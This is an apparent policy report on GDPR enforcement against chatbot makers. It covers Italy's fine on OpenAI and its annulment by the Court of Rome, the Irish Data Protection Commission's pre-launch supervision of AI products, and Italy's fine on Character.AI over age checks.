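| 7. Ask all users their age and keep minors out | Turned away under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had consented |
| 8. Submit a plan for age verification by 31 May and apply it by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company, in September |
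| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance | Ran a campaign without the Garante's agreement |

Seven of the nine conditions concern information, training and people's rights over their data. They helped people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the web. OpenAI later confirmed at a hearing that these people originally had no way to opt out, and that it created one only after the Garante intervened.

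The other two conditions concerned age and were not fully consistent. Condition 7 required OpenAI to exclude everyone who gave an age under 18, but condition 8 allowed teenagers with parental consent. OpenAI's age gate followed the more lenient rule from the start, and the Garante later counted the gate in the company's favour. As in the Replika case, no condition addressed what the chatbot should tell a user in distress.

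### Checking age with a selfie

Condition 8 led to a much stricter age check than the one at Replika. In May 2023 OpenAI sent the Garante a list of possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and questions to confirm a parent's consent. The Garante replied that the choice was the company's responsibility. After a short trial with Yoti, OpenAI settled on three methods:

- a selfie, from which software estimates the user's age;
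- a scan of an identity document;
- a credit card in the user's name, which Yoti checks with a temporary charge of 30 pence.

Yoti tells OpenAI the result and a session number, and nothing else. OpenAI introduced the system only for users in Italy.

A child cannot get past these checks by typing a false date of birth. However, OpenAI put the average error of the selfie method at 1.79 years, so the software could easily mistake a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old. An identity document showing that a user is 15 does not prove that a parent has agreed.

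The Garante never reported whether the system worked. It limited its findings to ChatGPT as it was on 30 March 2023, before any of these checks existed. In the Replika case, by contrast, it tested the new age gate before its final decision.

### The charges and the fine

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024. OpenAI defended itself in writing in March and at a hearing in April. The Garante adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. It upheld five of the seven charges:

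| Subject | Outcome | Completed, according to the Garante | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to notify the Garante of the data breach (Article 33) | Infringement | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| No legal basis identified before processing for training (Articles 5 and 6) | Infringement | 30 November 2022 | Part of €9 million |
| Inadequate privacy notice (Articles 5, 12 and 13) | Infringement | 30 November 2022 | Part of €9 million |
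| No age checks (Articles 24 and 25) | Infringement | 30 November 2022 | Part of €9 million |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered (Article 83) | Infringement | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |
| Children's consent (Article 8) | Dropped | – | – |
| False statements about people (Article 5) | Sent to Ireland | Still continuing | – |

The total fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of about €948 million. The maximum for the more serious infringements, 4% of turnover, would have been about €38 million. OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

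The legal scholar Theodore Christakis doubted that the fine was proportionate. In an article for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026), he noted that it was almost as high as the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, which many had criticised for mass biometric surveillance. But he found it hard to contest the underlying findings, writing that ChatGPT had launched in Europe without an adequate legal basis, proper notices or age verification.

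The Garante imposed more than a third of the fine for the failed information campaign. OpenAI had arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, bought space in two newspapers and published a web page. It also proposed producing an educational video with the Garante. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered messages on national radio and television, which the Garante also considered insufficient.

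OpenAI pleaded inexperience, saying it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, no marketing department, and about five weeks to organise the campaign. The Garante answered that the campaign was too short and too narrow to reach the public, especially non-users, who had no other way of learning that OpenAI might hold their data. This is a good reason to require a campaign, but harm to the public alone does not easily explain a fine almost 18 times as high as the one for the unreported breach. The Garante put much of the weight on OpenAI's failure to obey an order that was a condition for reopening the service.

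The Garante fined OpenAI and also ordered it to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. The campaign was to explain how ChatGPT collects data for training and how people can object or have their data deleted. The Garante had to approve the content first.

### A research preview with millions of users

OpenAI's main defence was that the GDPR did not apply to it when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had released the chatbot as a free "research preview", with an English-only interface and without targeting Italy. In its view, the law began to apply once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service.

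The Garante rejected this because the GDPR test is whether a company intends to offer a service, and whether users discover it is irrelevant. It inferred this intention from OpenAI's free, easy-to-use website, open to the whole world, and from the fact that OpenAI and its outside lawyers started documenting their legal basis on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch. The second argument is weaker, since a company may start this work because Europeans have unexpectedly begun using its service.

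The date mattered because OpenAI did not complete its first draft analysis of its legitimate interest in training until 24 February 2023, almost three months late if the GDPR applied from the launch. Like Luka, OpenAI relied on contract for the service and on legitimate interest for training, and infringed the GDPR by failing to identify and document a legal basis in time. The Garante left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest was valid, so neither Italian decision settles whether a company may use that basis to train a model on what people confide to it.

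OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It said it could not entirely exclude personal information, because a model needs it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. The Garante concluded that the processing potentially affected everyone in Italy whose information was on the public web.

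OpenAI later used people's conversations with ChatGPT to refine its models. It said that it first separated the conversations from users' accounts, filtered out identifiers and had people check that no identifiable or sensitive material remained in the labelled data. It also advised users not to enter sensitive information, but this does little for people who use ChatGPT to talk about an illness or a breakup.

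The Garante considered the poor privacy notice the most serious of the three infringements behind the €9 million. The notice was only in English, users could not read it before entering their details, and it contained no information for non-users. In it, OpenAI wrote that it might use users' data to "improve" its services and "conduct research". The Garante considered this too vague for users to understand that OpenAI trained a model on their conversations.

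OpenAI pointed to a pop-up, in place since the launch, which told users that its trainers might review their conversations to improve its systems. It also cited more than 170 posts, papers and articles about its work. The Garante replied convincingly that ordinary people had no reason to read the technical papers of a specialised research company, especially one that claimed not to have expected a mass audience. Its objection to the pop-up was more formal, that the information had to be in the privacy policy first and a pop-up could only supplement it. But many users who never open a privacy policy will have seen the pop-up, which was probably the more useful warning for them.

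The data breach started the case but was the least important part of it. OpenAI argued that it had reported the bug to Ireland within the 72-hour limit, with a breakdown by country, and had assumed that the Irish authority would inform the others. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time and so had to notify the authority of every country with affected users. It rated the infringement as minor, partly because it considered the exposed data ordinary, though that description fits the titles of private conversations less well than card details.

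### The small part played by children

The risk to children was one of the four complaints in the urgent order, and the lack of age checks was one of the five infringements in the final decision. The lack of age checks added little to the fine because the Garante treated it as connected to the failures on legal basis and notice. The fine for all three therefore could not exceed the maximum for the most serious one, the inadequate notice.

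In the formal charges, the Garante wrote that OpenAI had exposed minors to significant risks, including replies unsuited to their psychological and physical development. Its reasons for finding an infringement were mostly about contract law. OpenAI's terms allowed people aged 13 to 17 to use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, but the registration process did not establish whether a user was a minor or had that permission. OpenAI therefore could not show that it had valid contracts with teenage users, though it relied on those contracts to process their data.

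The Garante's finding concerned access to ChatGPT, so offering even a perfectly safe chatbot without an age check would have been the same infringement. The Garante cited no harmful reply to a child, no complaint from a parent and no estimate of how many minors used the service. OpenAI said it had received no complaints between the launch and March 2023. It described filters against sexual and violent content, tests by outside experts, and training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. The Garante summarised these measures at length but did not assess whether they protected children.

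The Garante dropped the charge on children's consent because OpenAI relied on contract, not consent, for users' access to the service. This reasoning is more straightforward than in the Replika case, where the Garante presumed that the company processed no children's data.

The Garante's findings against OpenAI did not address emotional dependence or adults in a fragile state, whom it had set out to protect from Replika. When it set the fine, the Garante wrote that the data had probably included special-category data, but it had not charged OpenAI under Article 9. This narrow focus is understandable for a general chatbot in early 2023, because the Garante had evidence of bad privacy notices but none of psychological harm.

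### What the European taskforce settled

The EDPB created a taskforce on ChatGPT on 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante had set its conditions. On 29 January 2024, the Garante announced the charges against OpenAI in a press release, *ChatGPT* (2024), and said it would take account of the taskforce's work. The taskforce completed its report on 23 May 2024.

In its decision, the Garante used the report to address one question, whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breach the GDPR's accuracy principle. The taskforce reasoned that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate information. A probabilistic model will produce some biased or false output. But users are likely to believe the output, so OpenAI must explain how the system generates text and how unreliable it can be. The taskforce added that OpenAI must still pursue accuracy even if it gives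 these warnings.

This establishes that a disclaimer is necessary but not sufficient. It leaves open how accurate a chatbot must be and what OpenAI owes a person whom ChatGPT falsely describes as a criminal. The Garante did not decide these questions either. Because OpenAI was still improving its models' accuracy, the Garante regarded any infringement as continuing and sent that part of the file to the Irish data protection authority.

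The taskforce also touched on the question that later decided the case in court. According to a footnote in its report, quoted in Christakis's article for the Cross-Border Data Forum, pending cases about infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature" should go to the lead authority. Italy used the same distinction to divide the file. The footnote does not mention infringements that had already ended.

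### The suspension of the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome on ten grounds, including the Garante's competence, the application of the GDPR from the launch date, each of the five infringements and the size of the fine. The lawsuit automatically suspended the order to run a new information campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million within 60 days. OpenAI provided the guarantee in May.

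Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, the day of the final hearing. The full reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and did not examine the other nine.

### Why the court said the case belonged to Ireland

OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante opened its inquiry. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment. This happened three weeks after the Garante had sent its charges and almost nine months before it imposed the fine. (Luka had also claimed an EU establishment, in the Netherlands, but could not prove it.)

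From then on the one-stop-shop applied to OpenAI, with Ireland as lead authority. The GDPR does not explicitly cover what happens to a case that another authority has already begun. The court turned to *Opinion 8/2019*, which the EDPB had adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion is not binding, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide to interpretation. Under the opinion, an authority must transfer a case to the new lead authority if the company creates its main or only EU establishment while the case is open.

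The Garante relied on the same opinion. It argued that the duty to transfer covers only continuing infringements, because the EDPB had written that the questions before it mainly concerned those. The five infringements in the decision had all ended before 15 February 2024 and so remained with Italy. The continuing ones, such as the false statements about people, had gone to Ireland.

The court rejected this argument for several reasons:

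- **The wording.** "Mainly" does not mean "only". A change of establishment takes time, so it will usually affect cases about long-lasting infringements, but it can also affect a case about one that has ended.
- **The cut-off point.** The EDPB had chosen the final decision as an objective moment after which a change of establishment no longer matters. The Garante reached its final decision in November 2024, after the change.
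- **Certainty.** It is often debatable whether an infringement has ended. If competence depended on this, a court would have to study the merits before it could say who was allowed to decide them.
- **Fragmentation.** Two authorities could end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here.

The wording argument shows only that the opinion does not exclude finished infringements, not that it includes them. The argument about certainty is stronger, and the Garante's decision illustrates it. To establish its competence, the Garante treated the inadequate notice as an infringement completed on a single day, 30 November 2022. When it assessed the gravity of the same infringement, it treated it as lasting four months. The infringement ended before February 2024 on either view, so the inconsistency did not affect the result here, but in a closer case it would.

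The Garante also invoked the principle that an act is governed by the law in force when it occurs. The court replied that the GDPR had applied throughout, and that OpenAI's new establishment in Ireland was a change of fact, not of law. To support its view, the court also pointed out that other national authorities had opened cases against OpenAI and passed their files to Ireland.

### The exceptions

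The court then considered whether Italy could keep the case under an exception. Article 56 lets a national authority handle a matter that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects people only there. ChatGPT affected users across Europe. Article 66 allows urgent provisional measures, but a fine imposed 19 months after the emergency order did not qualify. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Facebook case that another authority may also act if the lead authority decides not to handle a case. The Court of Rome held that none of these exceptions applied, but did not explain why for each one.

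It also cited two rulings in which Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, had upheld the Garante's powers over companies with a presence in Italy. OpenAI had no company or permanent organisation there.

The court found that the Garante had lawfully opened the proceedings in January 2024 but should have transferred them to Ireland as soon as the Irish authority recognised OpenAI Ireland. It annulled the whole decision, released OpenAI's guarantee and ordered each side to pay its own costs because the questions were new. Because the Garante lacked competence, there was no valid decision whose merits the court could review. The judgment therefore neither clears OpenAI nor confirms any of the infringements. It does not affect the 2023 orders, since OpenAI had challenged only the later decision.

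### Who can judge the launch of ChatGPT now

Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the annulment may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did before February 2024, and they find the court's reasoning on competence unpersuasive. PPC Land reports their argument in detail. The court held that Italy had lost its competence, but did not hold that Ireland had gained competence over earlier conduct. For example, OpenAI should have notified the Garante of the unreported data breach by 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI Ireland came into existence.

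The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried. Its *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the Irish authority will take up the alleged infringements, because the file "merely changes hands". The judgment partly supports this reading, since the court wrote that the Garante should have transferred the entire proceeding, which makes sense only if the Irish authority can decide all of it. The EDPB's opinion also lets a new lead authority use the evidence its predecessor collected. But an Italian court cannot oblige the Irish authority to accept that it has the power to decide the whole proceeding, or to use that power.

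Christakis and Monga also warn that other companies could copy the sequence by launching in Europe without an establishment, waiting to see which authorities act, and then setting up a subsidiary in the country they prefer before any authority reaches a final decision. The court made no finding that OpenAI had planned this, and the dates suggest otherwise. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the urgent order, and almost eleven months passed before Ireland recognised it. The incentive exists whatever OpenAI intended. Authorities can limit it by deciding faster, but a complex case can easily take longer than setting up a subsidiary. Christakis and Monga would like the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question.

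They also describe the fine as the only one imposed under the GDPR on a generative AI launch. That overlooks the Garante's fine against Luka, unless "launch" is meant very narrowly.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, which represented OpenAI together with the Italian firm Chiomenti, announced that OpenAI had won a "landmark" case. It correctly reported that the court annulled the fine and the campaign order, but did not mention that the court decided only the question of competence.

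PPC Land noted in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation. No appeal seems to have become public since. The Garante has taken the decision off its website, where a notice describes the removal as temporary.

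## Ireland as lead authority

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024. Since then, authorities elsewhere in the EU have had to refer complaints and concerns about ChatGPT to the DPC instead of opening their own cases, according to *ChatGPT aims to consolidate regulatory risk in EU*, a note from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). They can act alone only in emergencies or on purely local matters.

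ChatGPT's main rivals are in the same position, because their makers also run their European business from Ireland. In a press release of 25 September, the Data Protection Commission (2026) names Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI), Microsoft (Copilot), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and X (Grok) among the companies whose AI it has supervised. The list also includes the Chinese company DeepSeek, but this does not show that the DPC is its lead authority. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is not on the list, but the list ends with "and others". No company named is known mainly for a companion chatbot, so Ireland's role matters most for general chatbots.

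### Talks before launch

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does most of its work on AI outside formal proceedings. Its supervision team, which is separate from the staff who handle complaints and inquiries, talks to companies before they launch a product, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New responsibilities increase DPA workloads*. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox" that lets the DPC influence a design before any data processing starts.

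ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a table, is a typical case. The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Annual Report 2025* (2026) recounts how OpenAI told the DPC about the product in February 2025. The DPC read OpenAI's impact assessment, asked for a demonstration of the back end to see the safeguards for itself, and then recommended clearer information for users. OpenAI made changes and launched the tool in the EU in July.

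The same annual report describes three other cases that involved chatbots or the training of language models:

| Product or plan | First contact or pause | What the company changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Rewrote a help page, linked to it from the first screens and told users to monitor the agent | EU launch in July 2025 |
| Customer-support chatbot (Etsy) | March 2025 | Linked to a help page from the greeting and stated storage periods in the privacy policy | EU launch in September 2025 |
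| Training on members' data (LinkedIn) | March 2025 | Used less data from a shorter period, filtered out some sensitive pages and strengthened the exclusion of under-18s | Report to the DPC due within five months of the start |
| Training on adults' public posts (Meta) | Pause in June 2024 | Notified all users, simplified its objection form and added filters | Report to the DPC due after the first training run on EU data |

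For the two chatbots, the published changes affected only what users read about the product. The changes to LinkedIn's plans were more substantial because they determined whose data would enter a model. Keeping minors' data and sensitive material out of training would matter even more for chat logs, since people are more likely to confide in a chatbot than on LinkedIn.

If recommendations are not enough, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can ask a company to stop. Meta paused its training plans at the DPC's request in June 2024 and did not send updated documents until February 2025. The next step is court, where X agreed in August 2024 to suspend its use of personal data to train Grok. The proceedings ended the following month. The DPC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), its application for an international privacy prize, mentions "obtaining court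 orders" over AI, but the press release it links to about the suspension describes an agreement.

The DPC can also open a formal inquiry, which may end in an order or a fine. It can do so even after a company has followed its advice. In the LinkedIn and Meta cases, it said that it had "not approved or found compliant" the use of people's data for training. For LinkedIn, it said only that the changes had made further intervention unnecessary "at present".

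### Five years of supervising AI

The September 2026 report covers 2021 to 2025, when the DPC dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services. These include language models, agents, recommender systems, facial recognition and age assurance, so chatbots are only part of the total. Most of these contacts ended in recommendations.

The work has grown quickly. Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan told a conference in May 2026 that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies and other controllers, and that generative AI made up 79% of that share (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). Generative AI therefore accounts for about a fifth of all engagement. The DPC also reports that it initiated 200 of its 352 supervisory contacts with multinational technology companies in 2025.

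Transparency was the most prominent issue, coming up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. These decisions are outcomes of supervision, mostly recommendations, and not formal decisions under the GDPR. Some companies thought they had good reasons to say little, for example because a fraudster who knows how a detection system works may be able to evade it. The DPC replied that explaining a use of data afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand. It also criticised notices that are hard to find or that describe features the reader does not use.

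The other main issue was whether legitimate interest could serve as the legal basis for training, a question the Garante had left to Ireland in OpenAI's case. The DPC devotes seven pages of the report to legal bases.

The report devotes two pages to children and no chapter to companion chatbots or emotional dependence. The DPC lists child protection, legal bases, transparency and data minimisation as four areas in which it has obtained significant improvements. The clearest published example for children is LinkedIn's stronger exclusion of under-18s from training, which protects their data but does not affect what a chatbot tells them.

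This emphasis partly results from the method. Supervisors who review documents before a launch can spot a bad privacy notice immediately, but they can't tell how a lonely user will respond to three months of conversation unless the company has studied this and put the results in its impact assessment.

### The statement on private messages

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced the result of several weeks of talks about AI agents and other personalised tools. Several companies had planned to train models on data that such tools extract from people's private messages. After the DPC objected, the companies promised not to, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026).

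An agent with access to someone's email can read what other people have written to them. A friend who wrote about her depression, for example, has not agreed to this and probably does not know that the agent exists. The DPC normally declines to say whether a training plan is lawful, but it called training on private communications a serious intrusion into the lives of users and non-users, and said that such training does not comply with the GDPR.

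The DPC was less definite about special-category data. It said companies may not train on this data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", but did not specify which Article 9 exceptions could apply. Several companies have promised not to use such data for training, and talks continue.

The statement covers email and direct messaging but leaves open whether a conversation with the chatbot itself counts as a private communication. The DPC reminds people that they can opt out of training, which suggests it still accepts some training on users' data in principle. A user who types "I have stopped eating" into a chatbot may therefore have to rely on the company's promises about health data. To keep them, the company must recognise the sentence as health data and remove it.

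The statement also covers only training. An agent that reads a user's messages and uses them to make its replies more personal, or harder to resist, would raise a different problem. The DPC says it will continue to assess other data protection issues with agents, but does not mention emotional effects.

### What became of the OpenAI files

The Garante (2024) left any ongoing infringements by OpenAI, including ChatGPT's false statements about people, for the Irish authority to handle. The Tribunale di Roma noted that other national authorities had also sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

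Two years later, the DPC does not seem to have published any decision on the Italian file or announced a formal inquiry into OpenAI. Its annual report for 2025 lists no inquiry into OpenAI and discusses the company in the chapter on supervision. The DPC may be raising the false statements in its regular talks with OpenAI, but it has not said so publicly.

One smaller case does have a public outcome. In June 2023 a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used for training, and for the names of the companies it had exchanged their data with. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch authority in October. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) sets out what happened next:

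- The Dutch authority sent the complaint to Ireland on 2 April 2024.
- The DPC first wrote to OpenAI about it on 25 September 2024.
- OpenAI answered the complainant three weeks later, with a copy of their data and more information about training.
- The complainant replied that their data was still not easily accessible, and objected to its use for training.
- OpenAI explained on 4 November that it has no index of the people in its training data. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training.
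- The DPC asked the complainant to say if they were still dissatisfied, received no answer and treated the complaint as withdrawn. It signed the record on 9 May 2025.

The complainant got something useful soon after the DPC wrote to OpenAI, and most of the delay was on the authorities' side. But the case did not settle whether a company that cannot find everything its training data contains about a person satisfies that person's right of access by searching for an email address. The DPC considered the complaint suitable for a settlement because disputes of this kind can have an "obvious solution". That description fits a forgotten copy of an account file much better than a training set that nobody can search by person.

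### The inquiries into Google and Grok

The DPC has opened at least three formal inquiries into companies that make or host chatbots. The earliest, opened in September 2024, concerns Google's AI model training. Mondaq's *DPC publishes annual report for 2024* lists it among that year's new cases. The Google inquiry does not appear among the cross-border inquiries that the DPC completed or brought to a key stage in 2025.

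The other two concern Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that it was examining whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok's models. The questions include whether X complied with purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. At the end of 2025, after several rounds of questions, the DPC was still gathering information.

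The second Grok inquiry followed press reports that users could get the chatbot to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The DPC notified X of the inquiry on 16 February 2026, according to *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The inquiry covers the basic principles, the legal basis, data protection by design and the duty to carry out an impact assessment. CGTN (2026) reported that the European Commission had opened an investigation into illegal content from Grok on 26 January and that Britain's privacy authority had followed on 3 February.

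The inquiries into training do not concern psychological harm. The inquiry into sexualised images is more relevant, because a fake sexual image can cause severe distress, and the provisions on design and impact assessment require companies to consider such risks. But the people at risk are those shown in the images, who may never have used Grok. The DPC has not announced any inquiry into users' emotional dependence on a chatbot or into what a chatbot tells someone in distress.

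### For and against the Irish method

The DPC argues that early talks change products before they can do damage. By June 2025 it had made 97 recommendations to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to its application for the privacy prize. Google delayed and changed its Gemini chatbot after consulting the DPC, Commissioner Dale Sunderland said in Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*. Acting early matters particularly for training, because it is far easier to keep someone's messages out of a model than to remove them later. The December commitments are good evidence for the DPC's method on this point, if the companies keep them.

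Changes agreed with the DPC can also apply across Europe. Meta's improved objection form had to work in every European country where it offered the service. By contrast, the selfie check that OpenAI introduced after the Garante's order protected children only in Italy. The DPC also asked the EDPB for the 2024 opinion on AI models so that its advice to companies would reflect a common European position. But that opinion has gaps, so the common position is least developed on the rules that matter most for vulnerable users.

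Before the DPC began supervising ChatGPT, critics already doubted its willingness to act. When OpenAI moved its European operations to Dublin, CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Shifts EU Data Privacy Responsibility to Dublin Office* pointed to the authority's reputation for leniency. IT Pro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* said the move could spare OpenAI separate national investigations. That reputation is hard to reconcile with the €4.04 billion in fines the DPC has issued since 2018, including €530 million against TikTok in 2025, although none of those fines was for a chatbot.

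The complaint that the DPC is slow has better support. In 2018 a Facebook user asked Meta for data that its automated tools did not provide. The DPC did not issue a preliminary draft decision in the case until October 2025, and Meta challenged the draft in court two months later. Such challenges are part of the reason formal cases take so long. The DPC's chair, Des Hogan, told Euronews (2025) that companies were appealing all the decisions that followed its inquiries into children's data but were still trying to make the required changes. Supervision avoids this delay because it doesn't produce a decision that companies can appeal.

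The talks also produce little that outsiders can check. The December statement does not name the companies that planned to train on private messages, as Telecompaper noted in *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*. Users cannot tell whether a promise covers the agent they use, and journalists or researchers cannot easily test whether a company has kept it. Publishing the names and the text of the commitments would solve much of this without slowing the talks.

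The lack of precedent is harder to fix. LinkedIn changed its plans, but the DPC did not decide whether the revised training was lawful, so no other company or user can cite the case as a ruling on legitimate interest. Of the 208 cross-border complaints the DPC concluded in 2025, 163 ended in a settlement and six in a decision. Settlements suit people who want a copy of their data, but they are less suitable for questions that affect every company offering a chatbot, such as whether a company must assess the risk of emotional dependence before it gives a chatbot lasting memory.

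The DPC could still raise that question in supervision. It already requires LinkedIn and Meta to report on how well their safeguards work after training starts, and it could ask chatbot makers for similar reports on minors who get past age checks and on users who become distressed or dependent. None of the follow-up reports it has described publicly covers these subjects.

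## Character.AI in Italy

Users of Character.AI create virtual characters and chat with them, sometimes at great length. Its American maker, Character Technologies, had no EU establishment that would have put the case under another country's authority, so the Garante handled it alone. On 9 July 2026 the Garante announced that it had fined the company €158,000. Three months later Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, and in early December it announced a buyer for the platform, who would also receive adult users' chats.

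Luka had told the Garante that Replika was for adults only. Character.AI openly accepted older teenagers, so the Garante had to consider how to protect them on the platform as well as how to keep younger children out.

### An inquiry without an urgent order

The Garante opened the case on its own initiative on 7 November 2024 and decided it on 3 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, a chronology of the proceedings. Two weeks before the case opened, the New York Times had reported on the 2024 suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, writes that he had broken down mentally before his death, and links the breakdown to his romantic and sexual involvement with a character on the platform. The timing suggests that this news prompted the inquiry, but the Garante did not cite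 it as a reason when it announced the fine.

The chronology lists no urgent order against Character.AI like those the Garante issued against Replika and ChatGPT. As a result, Italian users did not suddenly lose a companion, but a faulty age check that the Garante discovered in April 2025 did not lead to a binding order until 15 months later.

### What the Garante found

The list of breaches changed little between the opening of the inquiry and the decision:

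| Subject | GDPR articles | Alleged in 2024 | Found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to demonstrate compliance | 5(2) | No | Yes |
| Privacy notice | 12, 13 and 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Right to object | 21 | Yes | No |
| Safeguards and default settings | 24 and 25(2) | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | 27 | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment | 35(1) | Yes | Yes |

The Garante's announcement, which Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) quotes at length, describes the problems with the privacy notice only as shortcomings. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR give some idea of what was missing. Article 13 covers data that a company collects from the person concerned, and Article 14 covers data it obtains elsewhere. For a chatbot company, data obtained elsewhere can include personal details in training texts, or what a user tells a character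 about a friend's troubles.

Character Technologies also produced its impact assessment too late. Mancino (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele*, reports the Garante's view that a company must assess the risks while designing a service, before the public can use it. This is the only one of the three Italian cases in which the Garante found a breach of the rule on impact assessments. The rule matters for psychological harm because it would require a company to write down what might happen if a 16-year-old became attached to a character. The published finding is about the date of the assessment and does not establish whether the company considered attachment.

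The company also appointed its EU representative late. A foreign company that serves people in the Union without an establishment there must name someone whom users and authorities can contact. Without a representative, an Italian parent with a complaint has to pursue a company in California. A representative does not count as an establishment, so appointing one did not trigger the one-stop-shop, which OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had triggered.

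Neither list includes Article 6 on legal bases, Article 8 on children's consent or Article 9 on special-category data. The Garante therefore did not rule on whether Character Technologies could lawfully train its models on teenagers' conversations, or on what basis it stored what they confided about health and sex. The most closely related allegation concerned the right to object, which is the main way for users to refuse training when a company relies on legitimate interest. That allegation did not lead to a finding.

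### The 15-year-old who gave their real age

Character Technologies told the Garante that it had at first used an age gate, which asked for a date of birth at registration. In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the gate was supposed to stop anyone under 16 from creating an account. In April 2025 the Garante tested the gate with a prospective Italian user who gave an age of 15 and was able to register.

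In the test, the user gave an age below the company's own limit and was still allowed in. Mancino treats this as proof that self-declared ages are unreliable, and the Garante also considers such checks easy to get around. But the more basic fault was that the software did not enforce the limit. Scanning an identity document would not have helped if the software had then ignored the result.

Character.AI's minimum age of 16 was two years above the Italian age for consenting to data use. In the Replika case, the Garante had used the company's age limit to argue that it collected surplus data. This time the Garante made no finding on data minimisation and relied on the duties to provide safeguards and protective default settings. This is a sounder basis, because those duties also cover the 16- and 17-year-olds whom Character.AI meant to allow.

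### The three orders

The Garante acknowledged that Character Technologies had made improvements during the inquiry, but ordered it to do more. The company had to:

1. make sure that its age checks work properly;
2. make sure that minors whom it has blocked cannot simply register again during a cooling-off period;
3. set minors' profiles to private by default.

It had 120 days from receiving the decision to report what it had done.

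The first two orders resemble the conditions for Replika. The third is new and follows closely from Article 25(2), which bars default settings that expose personal data to an indefinite number of people. Private profiles can protect teenagers from strangers, which is useful on a platform that has added a social feed, as Punto Informatico's *Character.AI non protegge i minori, una multa dal Garante* notes.

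Even when a teenager's profile is private, a character can still flirt, claim to be a therapist or plead with the user to stay. None of the three orders covers the content of replies, the time teenagers spend on the platform or what a character should do when a teenager is in distress.

The Garante justified the orders by citing the risks of generative AI in an entertainment service that minors can access, a description broad enough to include psychological harm. The general design duty in Article 25(1) would have been a better basis for orders about the conversations themselves, but the Garante found a breach only of Article 25(2), which covers default settings.

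### What the company had already changed

Character.AI itself introduced the most important protection for minors. Fortune (2025) reported on 29 October 2025 that the company was banning under-18s from its chatbots. According to TIME, the ban covered "open-ended conversations" and followed several lawsuits. In one of them, Megan Garcia alleged that a chatbot had encouraged her son, Sewell Setzer, to end his life. The company introduced guided stories for minors in place of free conversation. Harrison Dupré reports that in early 2026 it settled multiple lawsuits over self-harm and suicide.

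The ban went much further than anything the Garante later ordered, because it removed the kind of conversation in which a teenager might become dependent on a character. TIME links the ban to the American lawsuits. The Italian inquiry had been open for almost a year by then and may have added to the pressure, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The ban also made the age check more important, because a 16-year-old who could previously chat under their real age now had a reason to pose as an adult. The Garante's first two orders therefore support the ban, even though the inquiry began when older teenagers could still chat freely. The third order makes sense only if minors still have accounts, for instance to use the stories.

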